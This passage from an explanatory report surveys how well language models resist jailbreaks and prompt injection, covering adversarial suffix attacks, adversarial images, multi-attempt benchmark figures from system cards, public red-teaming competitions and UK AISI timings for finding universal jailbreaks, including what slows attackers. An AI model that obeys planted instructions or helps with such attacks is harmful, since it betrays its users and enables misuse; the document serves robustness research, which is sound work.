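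A model that learns to refuse a style of request instead of its content can also remain vulnerable to harmful requests in other styles. Xhonneux and colleagues rephrased 40 harmful requests politely, with no other attack. Gemma complied with 5% of them before CAPO and 10% after, a difference of two requests that could be chance. Mistral's rate fell from 42.5% to 15%, so it had learned to refuse more than a style of request.

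### Letting the model compute for longer

A developer can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, without changing its weights. Zaremba and colleagues tested this in 2025 by telling a model to ignore any text between two markers, where an attacker placed tokens meant to force a chosen output. As the model reasoned for longer, the success rates of various attacks fell towards zero. But with adversarial images, the longest reasoning reduced the success rate only from 46% to 39%.

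To explain this, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*. The hypothesis is that extra inference compute improves robustness more when the model's training data resembles the components of the attacked input. For example, a model that can't interpret an attacked image can't apply a safety instruction to it, however long it reasons.

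They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, a model that accepts images, with no, light or heavy adversarial training. In one test, the model had to name the shape of a soccer ball while a gradient attack changed the pixels to make it answer "Cube". The prompt told the model to trust the text over the image if they disagreed, and stated that the ball was round. To use more compute, the researchers simply repeated that statement. They averaged 12 such tasks:

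| Adversarial training | Attack steps needed, no statement | Attack steps needed, statement repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The extra compute mainly helped the model that was already robust. When the attacker could change the pixels only a quarter as much, the lightly trained model benefited too, and the attack never broke the heavily trained one in 100 steps. With the larger changes, successful attacks on the heavily trained model made the ball look like a cube, so "Cube" was a less unreasonable answer.

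Another test, on 200 adversarial images, is less convincing. Reasoning step by step raised accuracy from 38% to 44.5% without adversarial training, from 56% to 65.5% with light training, and from 62% to 73% with heavy training. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but the three gains are similar enough that the differences between them could be due to chance.

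If the hypothesis also holds for suffixes, longer reasoning should protect models trained on shifted embeddings more than ordinary ones. McDonald and colleagues attacked only images, so they didn't test this. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that more reasoning can increase the risk if the attacker can see the reasoning or the model acts autonomously.

### Repeated attempts on deployed models

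With each release, developers of leading models publish a system card describing how they tested the model. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The figures are from a prompt-injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and are the probabilities that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Sol, Terra and Luna are versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

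| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not given | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not given | 43.9% |

Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark, which is good evidence that fewer attacks of this kind work on it. OpenAI's best version barely improved on GPT-5.5. If every attempt on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time, but the observed rate was 20%. The successes must be concentrated in the easier scenarios, as they were with Best-of-N, so extra attempts add less than you would expect from the first column.

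Fifteen is also a small number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues' successful searches against Meta-SecAlign typically took 37 queries, so most would have failed with a limit of 15.

Figures from different cards are harder to compare. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The 63% is not comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because both the benchmark and the number of attempts changed.

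Attack success also depends on the setting. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports no successes within 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. Extra safeguards cut the last figure to 57.1%, so the 78.6% measured without them is more informative about the weights. For browser agents, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios.

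VentureBeat compared Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 with documents from OpenAI and Google, which had published less. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks, with no breakdown by number of attempts, and Google gave no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

Anthropic's September 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5.5 show that a model can resist planted instructions without refusing more of its user's harmful requests. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But in tests as a coding and computer-use agent, without Anthropic's production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Resistance to readable instructions also doesn't guarantee resistance to adversarial suffixes. A small Qwen model became easier to break with short GCG runs after Ehghaghi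 and colleagues trained it to refuse harmful requests.

### Large red-teaming programs

Gray Swan worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes to run a public competition that gave attackers more freedom than a fixed benchmark. In it, 464 people made over 272,000 attempts to use planted text to hijack agents without the user noticing. They succeeded at least once against all 13 models, so none is fully robust to these attacks (Dziemian, 2026).

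In a smaller test in June 2026, 6,000 injection attempts failed. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the subject closely, thinks frontier labs' training does make these attacks much harder. He still advises against using these models where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might succeed.

Some tests cover the whole system, including its filters. The research organization FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four systems into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while the tests found no reliable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, though the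 filters still blocked some harmless uses.

These results are encouraging for the systems, but they can't show that the weights are harder to break. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI also measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For requests about biological misuse, finding a universal jailbreak took ten minutes of expert time on the first system and over seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

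The effort needed to break a model also depends on the topic. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the head of AISI's red team puts it at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. By May 2026, the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026). This suggests that stronger protection may have spread beyond biology, although the three figures may come from different systems.

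Greater general ability doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Across the models in an earlier public competition, scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

### Why attacks can take longer

The expected time to find a jailbreak could rise 40-fold because an expert's ideas are 40 times less likely to work, or because each idea takes 40 times as long to develop and test. Even if working inputs became 40 times rarer, a great many could remain. In the earlier counting example, 2²³⁹ suffixes worked, and one-fortieth of that is about 2²³⁴.

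The comparison between the two systems can't show how much of the extra time is due to adversarial prompts being rarer. AISI's expert found and applied a publicly known vulnerability in the first system, while the second required a new jailbreak. If a developer blocks one well-known jailbreak, the next attacker has to invent another, which can take hours instead of minutes even if nearly all other adversarial prompts still work. The developers may also differ in how much they spend on safeguards.

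Poorer feedback can slow attackers even if all the same adversarial prompts still work. A model's refusal may show an attacker which part of a request to change, but a filter that always returns the same rejection doesn't. Fable 5 passed some queries to another model, whose replies showed little about what Fable 5 would have written. AISI's timings don't rule out poorer feedback as the explanation, especially since several companies had added monitoring by then.

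Account bans are less likely to explain AISI's results, because its testers work in partnership with the companies. Bans matter more for real attackers, who may have to start again with a new account. But the published times don't separate the effect of bans from that of other safeguards.

Any closed system is harder to attack without white-box access, but that can't explain why experts take longer to break the same system on one topic than on another. Davies reports that models with public weights are 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. That ratio doesn't measure how many more adversarial prompts work on open models, since anyone with the weights can also remove the refusal training or switch off the filters.

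The tests by Xhonneux and colleagues rule out more of these explanations. They had the models' weights, so GCG could use exact losses and no provider could ban their accounts. Only the training can therefore explain why GCG's success rate on Llama-2 fell from 42.5% to 5%. The training either made working suffixes rarer or made them harder for GCG to find. GCG was already missing many on the ordinary Llama-2, as the success of ADC+ showed.
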